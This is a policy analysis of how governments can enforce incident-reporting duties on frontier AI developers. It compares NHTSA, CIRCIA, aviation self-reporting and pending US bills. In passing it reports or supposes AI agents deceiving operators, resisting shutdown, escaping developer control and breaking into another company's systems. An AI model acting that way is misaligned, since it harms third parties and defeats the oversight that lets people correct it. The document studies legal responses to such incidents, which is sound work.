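The five days begin when the company has "notice", which includes a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the facts. The deadline therefore starts much earlier than under the state AI laws, where an unconfirmed complaint may not be enough for a reasonable belief.

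A company that does not know everything by the deadline must report what it knows and update the report later. If it reports late, incompletely or untruthfully, NHTSA can ask the Department of Justice to sue for the missing answers. The company also risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The fine for one missing report could exceed California's $1 million maximum after 36 days and reach about $10.2 million after a year.

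NHTSA has relaxed the order since 2021. The previous version required a report within one day for deaths, hospital treatment and crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after the most noteworthy crashes. NHTSA estimates that the changes, together with companies' greater experience, cut the yearly burden from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

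NHTSA also dropped a rule that required companies with nothing new to report in a month to file a statement confirming this. Such a statement gives the regulator a claim to check, and filing a false one is worse than forgetting a deadline. For NHTSA, the monthly statements had too little benefit to justify the burden. They could be more useful for AI, because few developers would have to file them and outsiders have fewer ways to notice an incident.

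### The Cruise crash report

The best-known failure under the order involved a company that did file a report. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), then in force, required Cruise to report the crash within one day and update its report within ten. Cruise filed on time but left out the dragging. That was the most important fact for a safety regulator, because it showed that the taxi's software had not recognised that a person was underneath.

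Three authorities later penalised the company:

| Authority | Date | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

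The penalties came to about $2.1 million, far less than the company was spending every day. NHTSA also required Cruise to submit a plan for complying with the order. In the criminal case, Cruise admitted the offence and agreed to cooperate with the government, and prosecutors agreed to defer the prosecution.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles had a much greater effect. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. It accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, among other things, and said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise soon halted its driverless operations across the country. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

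The permit gave California a quick way to act without relying on the fines. AI developers don't need a state permit to run a frontier model, so the offices that receive AI incident reports could not respond this way. The case also shows that a regulator needs a way to check a report even when it arrives on time. There was video of the crash, and more than one agency was asking questions. Similar evidence and scrutiny are unlikely when a model misbehaves inside a company.

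Companies have also mistakenly labelled driver assistance systems as self-driving, and vice versa, in their crash reports. NHTSA has had to work with them to correct the data. Daily fines can make companies file reports, but the agency still needs staff who can spot errors in them.

### What nine other industries suggest for AI

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares US incident reporting systems in nine settings: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Wei and Heim based the comparison on a framework they built from a literature review. Its seven dimensions include who reports, what they report and what happens afterwards.

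Few reporting systems try both to help an industry learn from its mistakes and to hold companies accountable, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People report more freely if they do not fear a fine, but without a penalty a company can keep quiet about its worst failures. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a protected voluntary channel alongside one that can lead to an audit.

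On this view, a mandatory threshold marks the events serious enough to require a report by law, while a voluntary channel can collect the many smaller ones that help people learn. The framework classifies the enforcement of reporting only as voluntary or mandatory by law, so it cannot show whether CISA's subpoenas would work better than NHTSA's daily fines. The study compares the designs of reporting systems, using cases chosen as illustrations, so it does not measure how much any penalty raises the share of incidents that companies report.

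CIRCIA protects companies that report and reserves the threat of enforcement for those that wait for a subpoena. This approach would suit AI well. A state office could send a request as soon as it saw a credible sign of an unreported incident, and a developer that answered honestly would keep its protection.

CIRCIA's protection for companies that report is harder to apply to AI developers. A company that reports under CIRCIA is usually the victim of someone else's attack, so promising not to use its report against it does the public little harm. But an AI developer may have caused the incident it reports. If an agent injured people because its developer had ignored its own safety procedures, a law that barred regulators from acting on the developer's report could shield the company responsible.

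NHTSA's experience has a different limitation, which is that witnesses and police reports give the agency many chances to learn of a crash that a company left out. Aviation regulators also have several sources. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, the US aviation regulator's systems captured an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%. Such overlapping sources make it possible to estimate how many reports are missing.

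AI regulators could create some overlap in reporting by taking reports from customers, cloud companies, evaluators and the victims of rogue agents. That would help with incidents that have effects outside the developer, but much less with those that stay inside it.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the first of the 2026 federal bills on 25 June. He wants the government to have the information it needs to act quickly when a highly capable AI system goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026).

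The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers. A developer would have to report within seven days of when it knows, or reasonably believes, that "reportable activity" has occurred. The Secretary would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

The list of reportable activity is much wider than those in the state laws. It includes a model's attempts to deceive its operators or resist shutdown, credible attempts to steal its weights, and the discovery of certain dangerous capabilities, even if nobody has used them. It also covers near misses in which only luck or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented serious harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly have been reportable, because the agents gained unauthorised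 access to another company's systems.

If no report arrives, the Secretary could inspect records, subpoena documents and witnesses, and order corrective action, including the production of missing records. Unlike CIRCIA, the bill does not require the Secretary to make a request and wait 72 hours first. After giving notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary could impose a fine of up to $2 million. Each further day would count as a separate offence, so the maximum for a report 30 days late would be $60 million. The Secretary could also ask the US Attorney General to seek a court order.

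Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most urgent reports within 48 hours of receiving them. Congress would therefore not learn through this channel about an incident that the developer did not report.

The bill copies many of CIRCIA's protections but not its distinction between information a company reports and information obtained by subpoena. It would bar governments from using "information submitted under this section" to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The bill does not exclude subpoena responses from that phrase, so a developer that stayed silent until Commerce subpoenaed it could claim the same protection as one that reported on the first day. Congress could fix this by adding CIRCIA's rule on subpoenaed information.

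### The FRONTIER Act, original and revised

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader bill in July with several colleagues from both parties (LegiScan's *US HB9925*). An earlier draft allowed 15 days to report an incident, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shortened this to 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and requires a report to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

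The bill uses the states' term "critical safety incident" but drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. A developer would have to report an escaped agent even if it harmed nobody.

If a developer failed to report, the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could sue for up to $1 million for each day of delay and for an injunction ordering the developer to comply. The fine would apply to every frontier developer, including startups with no revenue, which do not face such a fine under the state laws.

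The bill gives the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security no power to subpoena information that a developer failed to report. The Under Secretary could obtain it indirectly from "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each of them would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses the developer's safety measures and has access to the developer's records and staff. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident, and could see the unredacted results. For a smaller developer, officials would have to sue first and seek the evidence through the court.

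The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by emergency order, but only after finding that developing, releasing or internally using the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A missed deadline would not be enough. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

The original bill would have barred states from enforcing laws that impose new obligations on AI developers to report safety incidents, which would have put the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois in doubt. States could still have enforced general laws, including the ones on which California based its lawsuit against OpenAI.

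Trahan's revised bill would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but it would not set binding federal safety standards. The most important change for missing reports is that state attorneys general could keep enforcing stronger state duties if the federal regulator did nothing.

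The table compares the two House bills as introduced with the older systems. The last column assumes that the authority obtains the maximum fine for only one violation each day.

| Law or bill | Main deadline | Response to a missing report | Power to stop the activity | Maximum fine for a report 30 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | 72 hours | Request, then subpoena after 72 hours, then court | None in the reporting provisions | None, unless a court finds contempt |
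| NHTSA's standing order | Five days | Referral for a lawsuit to compel answers | Recalls under general vehicle safety law | About $836,000 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Seven days | Subpoena, inspection or order for corrective action | Corrective orders or a court injunction | $60 million |
| FRONTIER Act, original | 72 hours | Lawsuit for a fine and an injunction | Emergency order if catastrophic risk is imminent | $30 million |

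### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer released an advanced model, according to Transformer. This would make the government less dependent on incident reports, because a regulator that suspected a developer of hiding an incident could ask about it before approving the company's next release. A delayed launch could cost the developer far more than a fine, as the loss of its permits did for Cruise. But approval before release would not cover a model that a company only used internally, unless the regulator had other powers over it.

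The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator with access to the logs might notice an incident the company had not reported, even one that left no trace outside the company. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. A company like Hugging Face would then have a stronger reason to investigate a break-in and sue, and its lawsuit could expose what the developer had not disclosed. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

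Both proposals would also let the government block dangerous models, so officials who learned of an incident from another source could act without the developer's report. A reporting duty would still be needed, because evaluators may miss an incident among millions of transcripts if no report directs them to it.

### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

The White House task force's October 2026 demand that developers immediately disclose incidents has little legal force on its own. The executive branch can punish a private company for silence only if a statute requires disclosure or lets an agency require it, and Congress has not passed such a law for AI incidents.

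President Biden faced the same problem in 2023. His executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law about the country's industrial capacity, to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new order could take a similar approach, but developers could challenge it in court.

Agencies can also put pressure on AI companies by writing disclosure duties into their contracts, and a company that broke them could lose the business. A developer that did respond to the task force would have to tell the truth, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime. A company that stays silent does not normally commit that crime if it has no legal duty to speak.

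California or New York could give the demand legal force. If the reporting process that the task force is designing led to a federal guidance document, either state could designate that document as an alternative to its own rules, provided it met the conditions in the state's law. The document would then be binding on developers that chose that alternative.

### The case for automatic escalation

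CIRCIA's steps are staged, but an official has to decide to take each one. Under *automatic escalation*, a missed deadline would lead to the next step unless somebody stopped it. A state could add a procedure like this to its AI law:

1. Within a day of receiving credible evidence of an unreported incident, the office asks the developer whether it happened, when the developer found out and whether the danger continues.
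2. If the developer does not answer adequately within 72 hours, the office issues a subpoena. The head of the office can prevent this only by giving reasons in writing.
3. After another seven days without an answer, the office refers the case to the attorney general, and a daily fine begins to build up. A court can later reduce or cancel it.

The procedure cannot start automatically when a report deadline passes, because the office may not know that an incident occurred. Someone must first judge whether the evidence is credible. The office can then measure the developer's delay from the date of its own request.

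Speed is the main benefit. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and California's attorney general served his subpoena at the end of September. If an office had sent questions on 21 July and received no adequate answer, this procedure would have led to a subpoena on 24 July, about ten weeks sooner. OpenAI might well have answered, and officials would then have had the facts even earlier.

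Automatic steps would also protect officials from pressure. A regulator may hesitate to confront a company that employs many people in the state, or one whose goodwill it needs for voluntary briefings. If the law required a subpoena, officials would not have to decide whether to confront the company, and the company could not treat the subpoena as a sign of hostility. Developers would also know in advance what would happen if they stayed silent.

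CIRCIA's annual count of requests and subpoenas is a milder way to discourage inaction by CISA, because legislators can ask why the agency issued none in a year with many attacks. But they would ask long after the attacks, when the logs may be gone.

### Expertise, due process, trade secrets and bad facts

A subpoena helps only if the office can understand what the developer hands over. New York's AI office has only just begun to hire, and the records could be extensive: Anthropic's search for break-ins covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. A developer could send a small office more records than it can review and claim to have complied. Even at NHTSA, which has engineers and years of experience with crash reports, follow-up often took several days.

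This is a good reason to keep the first request short and to let the office hire outside specialists, as the EU's AI Office can for its evaluations. It is a weaker reason to wait, because an office without experts can still establish that an agent is running outside its developer's control and preserve the logs until someone qualified reads them.

Due process matters more as the consequences for a developer grow. A company that receives a subpoena can ask a court to narrow it before complying. US companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so they cannot withhold business records on that ground. An automatic request or subpoena therefore does little harm to a developer that a court could not undo.

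In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the US securities regulator could not impose fines for fraud through its in-house judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury. A developer fined by the Secretary of Commerce under the AI Incident Reporting Act would probably make a similar argument. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws avoid this problem by requiring an attorney general to sue for the fine, which is slower. A daily fine that builds up automatically but needs a court's approval would combine some of the pressure of an agency fine with the safeguards of a lawsuit.

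Developers will also worry about trade secrets. The records that explain an incident may reveal how a model works or how to defeat its safeguards, and a government database that held them would attract spies. Industry critics raised related objections to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

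Among the older systems, CIRCIA keeps reports out of public records, while NHTSA publishes most of each crash report and lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether it was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. AI incident records are usually more sensitive than crash data, so CIRCIA's approach fits them better. Officials could also read the most sensitive logs on the developer's premises. They would rarely need the model's weights to learn whether an incident had happened.

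The most serious objection is that officials could order the wrong model shut down, because when a developer has not reported, they may know only what a victim or a journalist has told them. Hospitals and businesses that relied on the model would lose the service while the dangerous one kept running. The FRONTIER Act would make such a mistake worse, because an emergency order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

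Under the bill, the Secretary must usually give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days at most. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. But if the danger is too urgent to wait, the Secretary can act without notice or a technical assessment. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the provisional order until a final one replaces it. A developer could therefore lose weeks of business to a mistaken order before a judge considered the evidence.

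These objections justify different rules for different powers. Regulators can issue requests and subpoenas automatically, because responding to a mistaken one takes only some staff time and legal fees. An order to stop a model should require a specific finding of danger. A developer's refusal to answer could count as evidence for that finding, since officials cannot rule out a danger that the company will not discuss, but silence alone does not show which model to switch off.

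## How reporting duties affect what staff record and tell each other

A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could discourage its staff from writing down what they find, but it could also make them pass bad news to their managers faster. The closest evidence comes from cyberattacks, where fear of lawsuits leads many companies to record less after an incident. There is very little evidence yet from AI companies.

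### The argument that deadlines discourage written concerns

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident.
2. A written concern is evidence of what the developer knew and when.
3. The state can fine a developer that reports late.
4. A developer therefore lowers its risk if staff leave their concerns unwritten or share them only with its lawyers.

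Suppose an engineer writes in a team chat on Monday that an AI agent has escaped the company's control and injured someone. If the company reports the incident eight days later, her message is strong evidence that it missed the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. If she had phoned her manager instead, the delay would be harder for an attorney general to prove.

The duty to report depends on what the developer knows, but staff can't avoid it in every state by not writing about an incident. Under the reasonable-belief test in Illinois, and probably in New York, an engineer who has read the logs has learned the facts whether or not she writes about them. In California, "discovering" an incident could mean reaching a conclusion about it, so staff there have more reason not to write their conclusions down.

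A company can gain time by not looking at the logs. None of the three state laws holds a company to what a careful developer would have found. US courts sometimes treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge, but they generally require proof that a person suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. That would be hard to prove against a company that simply ran few checks.

Evidence other than written concerns can also show what a company knew. The table lists four ways an engineer might handle logs showing that an escaped agent has injured someone, on the assumption that her knowledge counts as the company's.

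| What the engineer does | Does the deadline start in Illinois? | Evidence available to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Records the incident in the company's tracking system | Yes | The record itself |
| Tells her manager by phone | Yes | Testimony, and logs of who opened which files |
| Tells only the company's lawyer | Yes | The same logs, and her testimony about the facts |
| Never opens the logs | Probably not | Little, unless she was told to avoid them |

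A dated note can help a company too. If the engineer writes on Monday that she suspects a fault but knows of no injury, the company can use the note to show that its deadline had not started by then. Without it, the company would have to rely on her memory, perhaps years later.

The threat of a fine is the weakest part of the argument. The state fines are small for the companies that can receive them, and smaller frontier developers face none. Officials may not notice a late report, because the form is required to include the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it. A company has much more to fear from a lawsuit over the incident itself, which it could face even without a reporting law. In that lawsuit, a written warning could show that staff knew of a danger and did nothing.

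### What legal privilege can and cannot hide

Companies send sensitive matters to lawyers because of two protections in US law. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. *Work-product immunity* covers material prepared because a lawsuit is expected. Both can keep documents out of *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's records.

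Privilege protects what the engineer told the lawyer, but not the facts she described. She can still be asked under oath what she saw in the logs, and the logs remain available. Telling a lawyer does not stop a reporting deadline, but it makes it harder to prove when the company understood what had happened, because the discussion where it worked this out may be privileged.

Courts have become less willing to protect investigation reports from disclosure. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*, a law firm's analysis, describes a 2020 case in which a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach. Lawyers had commissioned the report, but a cybersecurity firm that the bank already employed wrote it. In 2021 another court refused to protect a report that the law firm Clark Hill had shared widely and used in its operations. The Legal 500's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity*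 notes that other rulings still protect such reports and that the outcome depends heavily on the facts.

A report is most useful when the engineers who can fix the problem read it, but the Clark Hill ruling gives companies a reason not to share it with them, because sharing it makes it harder to keep out of court.

### Record-keeping duties and penalties for false statements

Record-keeping duties limit what a company can leave unwritten. In the EU, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to document serious incidents as well as report them, and companies that have signed the code of practice must keep the relevant information for at least five years. Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

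The state laws require much less. California and Illinois require developers who redact a published document to keep the full version for five years, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's text. Neither law contains a general duty to record incidents or preserve logs. Ordinary US court rules require a company to preserve relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, but they do not require it to create any.

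The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives developers a reason to keep more records, because a developer that announces its models are under control can use this defence more easily if it has documented the checks behind the claim. But the ban does not penalise silence, so a developer could also protect itself by saying less in public.

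### How a deadline can bring bad news to managers faster

A reporting duty may lead developers to encourage staff to raise concerns, the opposite of what critics fear. If an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, a developer in Illinois can miss its 72-hour deadline before any executive hears of the incident. If the engineer learns the facts on Monday morning, tells her manager on Wednesday, and the manager tells the legal team on Friday, the deadline passes on Thursday, before the legal team knows. The company could have avoided this only by making it easy for her to raise the alarm on Monday.

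Before an incident happens, the company needs to give staff an alert channel that someone watches at night and a short description of what to report. It also needs to give a named person the authority to file a report without waiting for a committee. Engineers need to believe that a false alarm won't harm their careers, or they will wait until they are sure.

In California, a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover the governance practices it uses to carry out its incident procedures. Illinois will require the same from 2028. New York and Illinois also require large developers to name three contacts whom officials can call.

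Road safety offers some evidence that deadlines change how companies organise themselves. Companies staffed weekends and holidays to meet the old one-day deadline for reporting automated-vehicle crashes. This was a burden, but it shows that they built the capacity to report quickly.

The state laws do not make clear whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline. If only executives' knowledge counted, a company could delay the deadline by keeping bad news from them. If any responsible employee's knowledge counted, the company would have less time to report the longer the news took to reach executives. A regulator could encourage faster internal communication by announcing that it will apply the second rule.

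The two effects could also occur together, at different stages. A 72-hour deadline mainly affects the first alert, which needs only a few sentences. Fear of lawsuits mainly affects the later analysis of why the incident happened, which the state laws do not require. Developers could therefore become quicker to report an incident but more reluctant to write down its causes.

### What lawyers do after a cyberattack

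The best evidence on written analysis comes from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how attacks happened. The researchers chose firms that insurers often use or that were known for this work, and added people whom interviewees recommended.

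All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they told investigators not to write one as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". One lawyer said that about 75% of cases had a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at most 25% did now.

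Lawyers also shaped what investigators wrote and whom they told:

- Nearly all the lawyers helped to draft any report that was written. One gave investigators the rule "no adjectives, no adverbs".
- Several kept security recommendations out of writing, in case the client ignored one and then suffered another attack.
- Some required a lawyer to be copied into every email between the investigators and the company.
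- Most limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Technical staff sometimes had to leave a call once they had answered their questions.

Investigators said this made it harder to fix the problem. One pointed out that nobody can read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses for a company to block. Others said that technical teams had no report to cite when arguing for a larger security budget. Lawyers were also less likely to request a report when a company's security had been very poor, so the most instructive incidents were often the least documented.

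This advice also appears in a published law firm checklist, Akin Gump's *Protecting Privilege*, which suggests that companies consider sharing findings orally and having no written report.

Record-keeping duties did not fully solve the problem. One lawyer said that when privacy law required a company to document a breach, the firm wrote a separate report to comply and kept the privileged one confidential. An AI developer could do the same, giving the regulator a brief account while its lawyers kept the full analysis.

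Regulators had mixed success in getting information. One said they could usually arrange a call with the company's lawyers and technical staff, and often did not need a report to decide whether the company had broken the law. A state insurance regulator could generally compel answers because it could threaten a company's licence. Some lawyers did request final reports for heavily regulated clients, to show the authorities that the client had responded well. This suggests that strong regulators can encourage documentation, but the offices that receive AI incident reports cannot threaten a developer's licence.

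Work done before an attack was much less affected. Most interviewees thought companies had good reasons to test their security even though a court could later see the results. But lawyers sometimes softened the language of these assessments or stopped an alarming draft from becoming final.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common these practices are or prove what causes them. They did not record the interviews, but a note-taker attended each one and participants could correct a summary of the findings. They also did not interview companies' own general counsels. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, adds an online workshop to test the findings. It is not independent confirmation, because three of its four authors also worked on the first study and it also draws on 69 interviews.

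The study supports the claim that legal risk makes companies write less, but it is about confidentiality and lawsuits, so it does not show that a reporting deadline adds to the effect. The effect may be weaker at AI developers, because they are likely to investigate with their own engineers, who need detailed notes to retrain a model or repair its safeguards. But a developer whose own model has hurt people may have even more reason to fear a frank report than a company hit by a cyberattack, which is usually someone else's crime.

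### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has a reporting system designed to overcome this fear. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a dangerous incident, and the airline shared the lesson only within the company. That December, TWA Flight 514 crashed near Washington in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the reporting system the following year.

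The FAA soon gave the job of collecting reports to NASA. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its power to punish people would discourage them from trusting the programme. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has accepted voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others since April 1976.

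Anyone who reports their own violation can avoid a fine or the suspension of their licence. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

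The FAA can still record a finding that the person broke the rules. The words "should have known" also remove the benefit of ignoring obvious signs of a mistake, because the time to report it can run out even if the pilot never becomes aware of it. The state AI laws have no equivalent.

Two analysts read each report sent to NASA within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details before removing all identifying information and destroying the original. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of 2023, it had received almost 2.1 million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather.

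These numbers show that many people will report their own mistakes to a body that cannot punish them. Without a comparison group that lacks this protection from penalties, we cannot tell how much of the reporting is due to it. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the totals partly reflect how much people fly. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article in an aviation safety reference, advises caution with statistical claims based only on the number of reports.

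The aviation system would need changes to work for AI. It protects individuals who could lose their licences, but AI engineers have no licence and are more likely to fear being fired. It also excludes accidents, and most critical safety incidents involve a death or injury. It therefore suits near misses and cases of deception better than the events the state laws mostly cover. A company with many incidents could also lose its protection quickly under the five-year rule.

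### Little evidence from AI companies

No published study appears to examine how SB 53 has changed what AI developers' staff write or tell each other. The law has applied for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. A researcher would need internal messages from before and after SB 53 took effect, which companies have little reason to share.

Recent disclosures offer only indirect evidence. Anthropic searched its transcripts for break-ins and published the results, even though the search created evidence that others could use against it. That does not fit the prediction that companies will avoid knowing. But Anthropic widened its search only after it had found and disclosed several break-ins, and one company's choice does not show what others do.

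OpenAI disclosed 80 losses of control to California's investigators, so it kept at least some record of its incidents. The public record does not show whether the details that the attorney general still lacked were never written down, were privileged or were simply withheld. Because his lawsuit accuses OpenAI of acting "knowingly", lawyers at other companies may conclude that a written warning is dangerous whether or not a reporting deadline applies.

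### Confidential reports and private lawsuits

The states exempt incident reports from open-records laws, so a journalist or competitor cannot get one by asking the state for it. But the reporting laws do not stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit, or the attorney general from using a report as evidence. They also leave open whether a developer gives up privilege over its lawyers' analysis by including it in a report.

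Suppose an escaped agent injures a warehouse worker in Illinois. The worker cannot sue the developer for breaking the reporting law, but he can still sue for negligence. His lawyers could then ask for the incident report and use it to show when the company knew the agent was out of control.

A developer can reduce this risk by keeping its report short and factual, which the state forms allow. But a short report also gives the state office less information, so the lack of protection in lawsuits may make reports less useful even when companies file them on time.

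Under both the EU code of practice and the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should stop a claimant from arguing that a provider accepted blame by filing one, but the claimant could still use the facts in it. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and let courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a report.

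### Whistleblower protection and internal channels

Employees can pass on information that a company has not written down or reported. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects two groups:

- **All employees**, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law. This includes failing to report a critical safety incident.
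- **Covered employees**, the staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law.

California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to provide a channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month and share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. If a concern accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. The Illinois Act has similar rules. Both laws require the anonymous channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as an Illinois improvement on California's law.

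These channels make it harder to keep concerns unwritten, because each one produces a dated record. Directors who have received that record cannot easily claim later that they did not know. But a quarterly update is too slow for a 72-hour deadline, so a company needs to read new messages daily and send urgent ones straight to the person who files reports.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, another benefit is that a company has a reason to tell its staff when it has reported an incident, because an employee who does not know about the report may report the incident to the attorney general. Telling staff would spread knowledge inside the company, whereas lawyers often recommend limiting it after a cyberattack.

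The protections have several gaps:

- California's rules do not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel but "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone who makes an honest but poorly supported report could lose protection if the company discovers who they are.
- A covered employee who fears a disaster below the high threshold for catastrophic risk may have no protection unless the developer has also broken a law.
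- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation. The employee can also sue for damages, and the law makes it easier to prove the case by shifting the burden of proof to the employer.

Illinois has amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI Act in good faith. But the Act appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records, while the rules on these reports are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the mistake, but until then employees cannot be certain their reports will stay confidential.

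New York's AI law has no whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The state's general employment law gives whistleblowers some protection. It covers contractors and reports of dangers to public health, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it broader in these respects than California's general law.

### Safe harbours for AI developers

A *safe harbour* would protect a developer that reports in good faith from some of the legal consequences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed one as part of a wider system. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which employed two of the co-authors, so the proposal comes partly from a company it would protect.

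Under the proposal, developers would share information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other participating developers. Only governments would see commercially sensitive details, such as how a model was trained. Reports to competitors and outside experts could omit the developer's name, although Kolt and colleagues accept that readers might guess it from the tests described.

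They suggest three further measures if reporting becomes compulsory. A safe harbour would protect companies from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework". Governments would get the resources to analyse and respond to reports, and could also help developers prepare them. Companies would face penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which they expect would lead companies to build better internal reporting processes. They concede that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. In the interviews about cyberattacks, most companies kept testing their security without legal protection for the results, which gives some reason to doubt that this effect would be large.

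The main objection to safe harbours is that they may excuse negligence. A developer could ignore repeated warnings about an agent, report promptly after it injured someone, and then claim protection from the victim's lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues' wording does not settle whether this could happen. Liability "arising from participation" could mean only liability caused by the report, such as a claim that it revealed a customer's secrets. It could also mean liability for the reported incident, and the objection is serious only under this wider meaning.

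Schwarcz and colleagues propose a different solution for cyberattacks. They would create a privilege for everything a company writes while responding to an incident, including messages between its technical staff. The company would keep the privilege even if it shared the documents with regulators or insurers. In return, it would have to disclose a standard set of facts that regulators and claimants could use. The new privilege would not cover records from before the incident. They argue that existing federal laws such as CIRCIA protect companies that share information but do little to make them write it down.

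| Design | What it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style waiver | An individual's licence and money, after a prompt report | Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents |
| Kolt and colleagues' safe harbour | A developer that takes part in reporting | Negligent or deliberate misreporting |
| Schwarcz and colleagues' privilege | Documents written in response to an incident | Earlier records and a standard set of facts |
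| CIRCIA-style limits | The report itself | The company's ordinary records |

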